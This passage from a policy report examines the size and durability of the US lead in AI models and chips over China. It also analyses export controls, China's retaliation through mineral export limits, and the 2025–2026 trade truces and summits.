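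Pooling makes larger projects affordable, but it doesn't remove the dependence on imported chips. The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, all imported. India has an Emirati-financed supercomputer that runs on American chips. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Such projects help a country cope with losing access to a model, but they offer less protection if Washington blocks chip sales to it.

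Falling back on open-weight models also depends on whether the United States allows it. After reports in July 2026 that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 start-up founders and companies protested. Two days later, a separate coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open models. Despite this support, allies could still lose both American models and permission to use Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips in their own countries to run them.

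## How large the American lead is and how long it may last

A country that falls back on Chinese open-weight models gets roughly the capabilities that the best American models had some months earlier. In the dispute over whether to pursue denial or an early deal, the size of this gap matters less than its trend, because a growing gap favours waiting and a shrinking one favours negotiating now.

The gap could also hold steady. An eight-month lead can last much longer than eight months. If both countries improve at the same speed, China will still be eight months behind in 2030.

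### Months behind in models

Researchers usually measure the lead by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. To put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability level that best explains each model's scores. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

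CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, used a similar method on DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. It ran nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and chose them before it saw any results. The Chinese model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics. But it scored 46 percent on abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78 percent. Overall, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, the gap appeared to be only two months.

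Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller still. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at coding the visible parts of websites. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, found that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most of its weight to short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's score, and it trailed a seven-month-old American model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

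Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a related index designed for comparisons over time. On that index, Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after an American model had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A gap measured this way drops on the day of a Chinese release and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so headlines written on release day report it at its smallest.

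Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability in simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the two models did about equally well on three new networks. Kimi, the Chinese model, was four to five months behind Mythos 5, which dates from June.

| Source | Chinese model and test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
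| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023, combined index | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro, benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, preliminary Epoch score | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, index for comparisons over time | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
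| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated cyberattacks | 4 to 5 months |

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train for the kinds of tasks on the test. American developers can do this too, so the difference suggests that developers of open models do more of it or gain more from it.

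The size of the measured lead also depends on which skills are tested. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 hacking tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for K3 included no hacking tests.

Almost all these comparisons use released models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models in July because they were unsure what the law would let them release. If so, the public figures understate the lead. A foreign buyer can only use what is on sale, so the gap in released models is the one that matters in a negotiation over access. Unreleased models would matter more in a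 military confrontation or a race to superintelligence.

A gap in points is harder to interpret than a gap in months. Stanford University's *AI Index* put the American lead at 2.7 points on a leaderboard, but a negotiator can't work out from that figure how long China would need to catch up. Converting points to months can mislead even on a single scale. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

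The lead can also be measured forward, by how long Chinese models will take to match a new American one. In scaling01's projection from the trend in Epoch's scores, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release in April 2026. The same trend put them only six months behind when looking backward. The forward gap is more useful for deciding whether to wait, because it estimates how long the leader will be the only one with an ability.

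The trends conflict too. scaling01's extrapolations have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. In hacking, open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months, according to AISI's study of 70 narrow tests, described in *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026). In December AISI thought the gap had "broadly held" since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported in late November that the gap might grow to as much as nine months.

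China probably trails the United States by three to five months on broad public tests and by six to eight months on harder or private ones. The gap has narrowed since early 2025 on some measures, but there is no good evidence that it is on course to close.

### Chips and computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses company accounts, analysts' figures and chip sales to estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Adding Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, would bring it to roughly 8 percent.

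China's own production isn't closing this gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026 while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in H100-equivalents, its expected output is 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent. The comparison also leaves out the chips Google designs for itself.

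What holds Huawei back most is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch built its estimate by adding up every source of memory that Huawei could use in 2026:

| Memory | Huawei chips it could support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled more recently | 80,000 |

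Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of it this year. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach about 11 percent.

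As Chinese memory production grows quickly, Huawei's chip designs become the bigger problem. Its manufacturing partner can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. In Epoch's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from domestic suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The 2030 forecast is rough, but Huawei would have to produce more than five times the forecast amount to match Nvidia's 2028 output.

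Satellite pictures offer a partial check. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They used signs such as spinning cooling-tower fans to judge which buildings were running, and estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment. The site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

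Horinger is only one Chinese site, and not the largest. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another in the same region, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents and a projected 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. The projected capacity would be about a third of what Colossus 2 has now, and the expansion alone would take the equivalent of 30 percent of Huawei's 2026 output.

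### How a follower catches up with fewer chips

The large American advantage in chips produces a lead of only a few months in models, partly because copying a result takes less compute than reaching it first. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer eight months behind needs about half as much as the leader did. The actual saving may be larger. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about a tenth of the training compute, though Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

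Some of the saving comes from published research, and some from knowing which approaches worked for the leader. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more direct. A developer can train its model on the stronger model's answers to thousands of questions, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts. Anthropic says it has traced such activity to Chinese developers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of distilling Anthropic's models. K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation but don't prove it. A developer that relied entirely on distillation could never take the lead, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of China's progress comes from it.

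Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate equals about a third of the country's computing power. Customs records suggest that one route may run through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

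Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter the country. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cited a South China Morning Post report that foreign cloud services would give China computing power equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, China gets more computing power from rented chips than from Huawei's 2026 output. The forecast came before the American rule on remote access in November, which could considerably reduce how much computing power China rents.

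China's domestic chips contribute more to running models than to training them. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips, about half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and has no current plans to train on them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable and poorly documented software. This may be changing, as Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

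China's clearest advantage is in electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*) argue that its new power plants could help narrow the gap. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it doesn't help much while chips are scarcer than electricity.

The United States could also narrow its own lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

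### What could widen the lead

Several of these routes may be closing at once. Huawei is running out of foreign memory, American developers are trying to stop distillation, and Washington now restricts remote access. Chinese developers also have less money than their American rivals to replace what they lose. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

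AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect than any of these. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead when their models become good enough to double the speed of research, and Chinese developers get the same benefit when they reach the same level. In the eight months China takes to get there, the Americans make as much progress as they previously would have in 16. Once both are working at double speed, China is still eight months behind, but those months contain twice as much progress as before. If each new generation of models speeds up research further, the gap in progress keeps growing even though the gap in time stays at eight months.

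That calculation assumes that China gets none of the speed-up until it has built an equally good model, which is probably too pessimistic about China. On KernelBench, a test of writing the fast, low-level code that research experiments need, scaling01 found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the best American model then on sale. Chinese researchers might therefore get some of the speed-up almost as soon as American researchers do. They would still need chips to run the experiments, and a chip shortage would hold them back more once ideas were easy to come by.

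### What the months are worth in a negotiation

McGuire's four-month doubling matches the rate scaling01 reports for growth in the length of software tasks AI models can handle, measured by how long the tasks take people. At that rate, a model with a three-month lead can handle tasks 1.7 times as long, and one with an eight-month lead can handle tasks four times as long. The value of the lead to a government depends on the tasks it needs done. If they take people two hours and the free Chinese model can already do them, the American lead is worth almost nothing to that government. If they take eight hours and only the American model can do them, the government might concede a good deal for access, but only for the months until a free model can do them too.

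The value of a few months' lead is clearest in cybersecurity. A country with early access to a model that finds software flaws can fix its own systems before criminals can download an equally good model. If that protection were worth 1 unit a month, a three-month lead would justify a concession of at most 3 units, and an eight-month lead would justify at most 8.

A lead of months gives the United States less leverage in negotiations with China. The talks that led to the 1963 test-ban treaty took five years, and no model stays ahead for that long. An American negotiator therefore has to rely on the United States continuing to produce better models, rather than on the advantage of any one model. The American lead in computing power is more durable, though the United States can't use it fully without its allies. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and could stay that far behind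 until 2030.

Better measurements could settle part of the dispute. The most useful would be private tests of American and Chinese models, including the strongest unreleased ones, run on the same dates several times a year. Governments could probably arrange this for their own companies but would have trouble getting a rival to take part.

An Epoch score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be easier to get. The model beat Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5's Epoch score is nearly the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also beats Fable 5 on Epoch's index, a Chinese model reached that level about seven months after Mythos Preview and four months ahead of the trend. That would be good evidence that the gap is closing. But Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier on Raschka's index than on Epoch's, and the same may be true of K3.1 Pro.

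Huawei's output in 2027 will test McGuire's view that Washington should widen its lead in models before it negotiates. If output falls sharply once the foreign memory runs out, as Epoch's model implies, and Chinese models then slip further behind, the case for waiting gets stronger. If Chinese models keep pace despite a chip shortage, a wider American lead in compute won't produce the wider lead in models that McGuire wants.

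## What withholding chips has won from China, and what it has cost

A chip shortage could slow Chinese developers for years without making Beijing agree to anything. Supporters of withholding chips hope it will eventually do both, because China should accept terms it refuses today once it has fallen far enough behind. Critics think withholding chips mostly provokes retaliation. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames American controls for Chinese restrictions on minerals, for the lack of international rules on AI safety, and for hundreds of billions of dollars in costs to the chip industry, though it gives no breakdown of those costs.

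The two governments have made enough moves since October 2022 to test these claims. But tariffs and chip controls overlapped from 2025, so it is often hard to tell which of them China was responding to.

### From chip controls to mineral controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it rarely granted them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed under the limits, and a year later Washington tightened the limits to cover them. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and blacklisted companies across the Chinese chip industry. Each round worsened China's outside option, because China would have fewer and weaker chips if it never reached a deal. But Washington didn't name a concession that would get the controls lifted.

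China responded by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite. In December 2024, the day after the latest American controls, it stopped nearly all sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for products with both civilian and military uses. It also banned sales of such dual-use goods to American military users. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) counts gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials that China brought under export controls between 2023 and 2026.

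The earlier bargaining example shows how denial can succeed and still leave the leader worse off. With outside options of 40 for the United States and 10 for China, the split was 65/35. If chip controls push China's option down to 0, the split becomes 70/30. If China then withholds minerals and cuts America's option from 40 to 20, the split becomes 60/40, which leaves the United States with less than its original 65. A deal would then add 80, rather than 50, to what the two countries could get without one, so both governments would have more reason to settle.

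### The 2025 tariff fight

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced broad new tariffs, and within days the American rate on Chinese goods had passed 100 percent. China raised its own tariffs in return. On 4 April it also began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

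The rare-earth licences can't have been a response to the block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington imposed later that month. They look more like a response to the tariffs. The gallium ban is better evidence for the critics' argument that chip controls provoke retaliation.

Rare earths were the stronger threat. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy, China makes 94 percent of the world's sintered neodymium magnets, the most widely used kind, and the United States is their second-largest buyer after Germany. Both governments soon paused their highest tariffs, and Trump extended the American pause in August (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs*, 2025).

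In late September 2025 the Commerce Department applied its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. This affiliates rule made it much harder for blacklisted Chinese companies to buy American technology through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced its broadest mineral controls so far, covering five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. Baskaran (2025) noted in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* that the controls applied even to products with trace Chinese content and gave Beijing more leverage just before Trump and Xi met.

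The October controls' reach beyond China did the most damage to America's outside option. An American company that couldn't get a Chinese licence might still have bought from a Japanese or German manufacturer that used Chinese material, but the controls would have let Beijing block that route as well. Washington had long used the same approach to restrict China's access to foreign-made chips.

### What each side gave up at Busan

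Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Tariffs above 100 percent would have returned if they had let the previous arrangement lapse in November, according to Global Trade Alert. The table gives the main terms from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
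| Export controls | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Suspended the October 2025 controls; promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| Tariffs | Cut 10 percentage points; kept higher tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026 | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 |
| Shipping | Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year | Removed its countermeasures and sanctions on shipping companies |
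| Farm goods | – | 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 |
| Other | – | Limits on chemicals used to make fentanyl; an end to investigations of American chip companies |

The cut took the overall American tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, as Down To Earth reported.

The affiliates rule was a month old and the October controls were three weeks old, so suspending both mostly returned the two countries to where they had been in September. The soybean purchases were worth a lot to American farmers, but 25 million tonnes is roughly what China bought in 2024, before the tariff fight. The United States kept its older chip controls, and China kept its April licensing system for the seven rare earths.

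Each side had therefore used its new restriction to get the other's removed. China did somewhat better, because it also got a tariff cut, though it had to accept limits on the fentanyl chemicals. Nothing in the deal suggests that three years of chip controls had made Beijing more willing to concede.

### Mineral shipments after the truce

The White House said the general licences would amount to the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. A comparison of trade figures by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doesn't support this. American imports of the restricted rare-earth metals and compounds from China averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before April 2025 and 19.3 tonnes a month from November 2025 to September 2026, a fall of about 75 percent, according to IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of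 Xi talks* (2026).

CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* found that China's gallium exports to the United States had not meaningfully resumed. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

Finished magnets have fared better, but Chinese shipments to the United States in the first part of 2026 were still 20 percent below their 2022–2024 average, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that they fell to 512 tonnes in August, a fifth less than in July, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

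This pattern suits China because American factories keep buying its magnets, while companies that want to make magnets elsewhere struggle to get the materials. The difference could also come from officials who fear that raw materials will end up in weapons. A general backlog is less likely, because CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* found that European imports had rebounded while American imports had not.

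Washington seems to have lowered its expectations. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House said in a summary that China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and other rare earths. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* pointed out that the summary did not repeat the earlier claim that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls.

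The truce gave the United States time to look for other suppliers. In *The Rare Earth Pause* (November 2025), Herndon predicted that China's mineral threat would not "hit anywhere near as hard" a year later. That was too optimistic. By November 2026 the second Trump administration had signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals, but most were not legally binding (Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026)). High prices outside China should eventually attract new producers, so the threat may still weaken, but more slowly than Herndon expected.

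### Offering chips that China would not take

While China held back minerals, the United States began offering it more chips. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the early export controls. It is slow at training models but useful for running them. Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the reversal was part of a deal over magnets. If so, China had used its rare-earth licences to get an American chip control loosened within about three months.

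In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump offered the H200, which is more than six times as fast at AI arithmetic, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Neither arrangement required anything of the Chinese government.

Washington eventually cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In July 2026 an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

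The approvals covered roughly 750,000 chips. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so Beijing was refusing computing power equal to about 85 percent of Huawei's expected output for the year. The most likely explanation is that, even though China is short of chips, Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and not depend on a supplier that Washington has already cut off once. Caixin Global (2025) described the Busan truce as time for China to reduce its reliance on Western chips. Beijing may also have hoped that refusing would bring a better offer.

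Chinese companies could wait because they were renting better chips abroad. Between April 2024 and February 2026, an American subsidiary of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker, shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The servers' end users included ByteDance and Alibaba, according to *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026).

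Suppose H200s at home are worth 10 to a Chinese company, rented Blackwell chips are worth 8, and the company can't have both. If Beijing refuses the H200s, the company can still rent Blackwells and is worse off by only 2. If it can't rent them either and its next-best choice is worth 3, it is worse off by 7. Closing the rental route should therefore make an offer of H200s more valuable to China.

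Mallaby's idea of trading the controls for an AI agreement depends on Beijing badly wanting American chips. Chinese companies clearly want them, but Beijing has turned down a large number of chips. Washington may have to offer its newest chips, or an assurance that it won't cut off supplies later, to get much in return.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued its licensing rule for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule also covers data centres that serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

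According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule on remote access to GPUs applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. About 760 H100s would reach that limit. The rule adds up data centres that operate as a linked network, so a cloud company can't stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several linked sites. It also applies to data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

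Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future American chips. By one earlier estimate, Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad in 2026. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, the rule could weaken China's outside option more than any other measure since 2022.

China had threatened to retaliate against the rule, but a week later it passed up a chance to do so. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was about to expire, and on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). The separate ban on sales to American military users stayed in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

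This is evidence against the view that every new chip control brings immediate retaliation. China may still retaliate later, and a two-month extension instead of a year-long one lets it renew the threat often. It had already retaliated during the truce, though with weaker measures. In August it answered several American restrictions on Chinese companies with tighter controls on drone exports, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties on six American entities (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)).

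The three summits of 2026 produced more on trade than on technology. After the Beijing summit in May, the two governments set up a Board of Trade. The American trade representative said they hadn't discussed chip export controls. In Washington in September, they extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed to discuss matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. They also announced a deal on American coal for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Fulco reported in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that they made no progress on minerals.

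Trump and Xi settled neither the new chip rule nor the mineral licences at their hour-long meeting in Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The tariff cuts also remained unfinished, and the Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, only six days earlier. The presidents had made some progress on communicating about AI risks.

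The unfinished business comes due within about six weeks:

| Date | What expires or takes effect |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and China's suspension of its October 2025 controls |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban |
| 17 February 2027 | The licensing deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies |

### Bargaining at home

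In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator has to reach a deal with a foreign government and also get enough people at home to accept it. In Putnam's terms, a government's "win-set" is the set of deals that enough people at home would accept. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose American politics rules out any deal that gives the United States less than 60 out of 100, and China's leaders need at least 30. Any split between 60/40 and 70/30 is possible. If Congress raises the American minimum to 68, the president has less room to compromise but should get better terms, because he can truthfully say that Congress would reject anything lower. If Congress raises it to 75, no deal is possible. Domestic opposition can therefore strengthen a negotiator, up to a point.

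A constraint on a negotiator helps only if the other side believes in it, and Washington has sent mixed signals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and much of the National Security Council staff wanted tighter chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, wanted a softer approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) made the split public by describing the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. China could reasonably doubt that the Commerce Department will enforce a rule it resisted.

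Earlier that month, Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators had been examining since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China, but the Commerce Department was reluctant to designate it a potential security threat. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported that Trump defended the delay by saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". If that was the real reason, China gained a concession outside any formal agreement because the United States feared retaliation.

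Nvidia and other chipmakers want to sell to China, or at least to the data centres that serve it. The US government also has a financial interest in those sales because it takes a share of H200 revenue. This makes a US promise to relax the controls more believable, since the government would gain from honouring the promise, but it makes a threat to maintain the controls less believable.

Some supporters of the November rule fear that Trump will trade it away in talks with Xi, but a hostile Congress would make that politically riskier. House Democrats have asked for records of the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and their party takes control of both houses in January. Opposition in Congress might help Trump demand more for the rule, but it also gives Beijing reason to doubt that any relief would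 last.

Farm purchases are easier to agree on, because both presidents can present them as a success. An analyst told Ng that a farm deal would help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states. China can win American support for a deal by buying farm goods, without giving up anything in AI. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that Bessent said in September that China was meeting its soybean commitment for 2026 but falling short on other farm goods.

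Chinese politics is harder to observe, but companies there seem less able to resist their government. Alibaba and ByteDance had permission to buy H200s, but customs stopped the chips. This weaker resistance makes a Chinese refusal more credible than an American one.

### Slowing China and winning concessions

McGuire could fairly reply that his plan calls for the controls to widen the lead first and for bargaining to come later, so it never aimed to win concessions by 2026. He welcomed the November rule as the first "good-faith effort" in a year and a half to close loopholes, so he doesn't think Washington has really tried maximum pressure. The controls have also helped keep China's share of the world's AI computing power small, and that alone could justify them.

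But retaliation can also stop the controls from slowing China. After China restricted rare earths, the United States allowed H20 sales again, suspended the affiliates rule and delayed action against Megaspeed. Each decision had other causes too, including lobbying by chipmakers. Still, a strategy that needs years of steady pressure is at risk of failing if China can get the pressure eased every few months. To make McGuire's plan work, the United States probably has to find other sources of rare earths and gallium before it tightens the controls much further.

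The record may also make threats look less effective than they are. A government that takes a threat seriously may give in before anyone carries it out, and outsiders may never hear about it. The controls Washington imposed are more likely to be cases where China had refused to give in or Washington had asked for nothing.

The chip controls have not yet won a clear concession from China. For a concession to be clear, Washington must have demanded it before acting, and China must have previously refused it. It must also go beyond cancelling China's own retaliation, and trade figures must show that China kept to it after the summit. China's October 2025 controls come closer to meeting this standard, since the United States suspended the affiliates rule three weeks later, although China had to suspend its own controls in exchange.

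Washington could use the November rule to get a better result by offering to postpone the February deadline if monthly American imports of the restricted rare earths returned to their old level of 76.8 tonnes and stayed there. If imports rose only after that offer, and rose faster than Europe's, the rule would probably be the reason. If Washington postponed the deadline and China only extended its pause by another two months, the United States would have given up some of its pressure on Chinese computing power and still be short of rare earths.

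## Whether a lead can produce an AI safety agreement with China

The United States has also asked China for promises about AI itself. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed that humans will control nuclear weapons and that each will warn the other about serious AI incidents. According to the United States, they have also agreed that humans will take part in military decisions that use AI. None of these agreements limits what AI either country may build.

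Crediting the American lead with any of these agreements requires evidence that what Washington could offer or withhold led China to give up something it wanted to keep. The lead made no difference if China would have made the same promise to a country that was not ahead of it in AI.

### Geneva and the nuclear pledge

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. According to Brookings, they stalled over whom each side had sent. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls, which the Americans had not come to negotiate. China-US Focus (2024) reported that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

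The American government called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, Beijing's summary of a meeting between Wang Yi, its top diplomat, and the American national security adviser pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The second round took place two years later.

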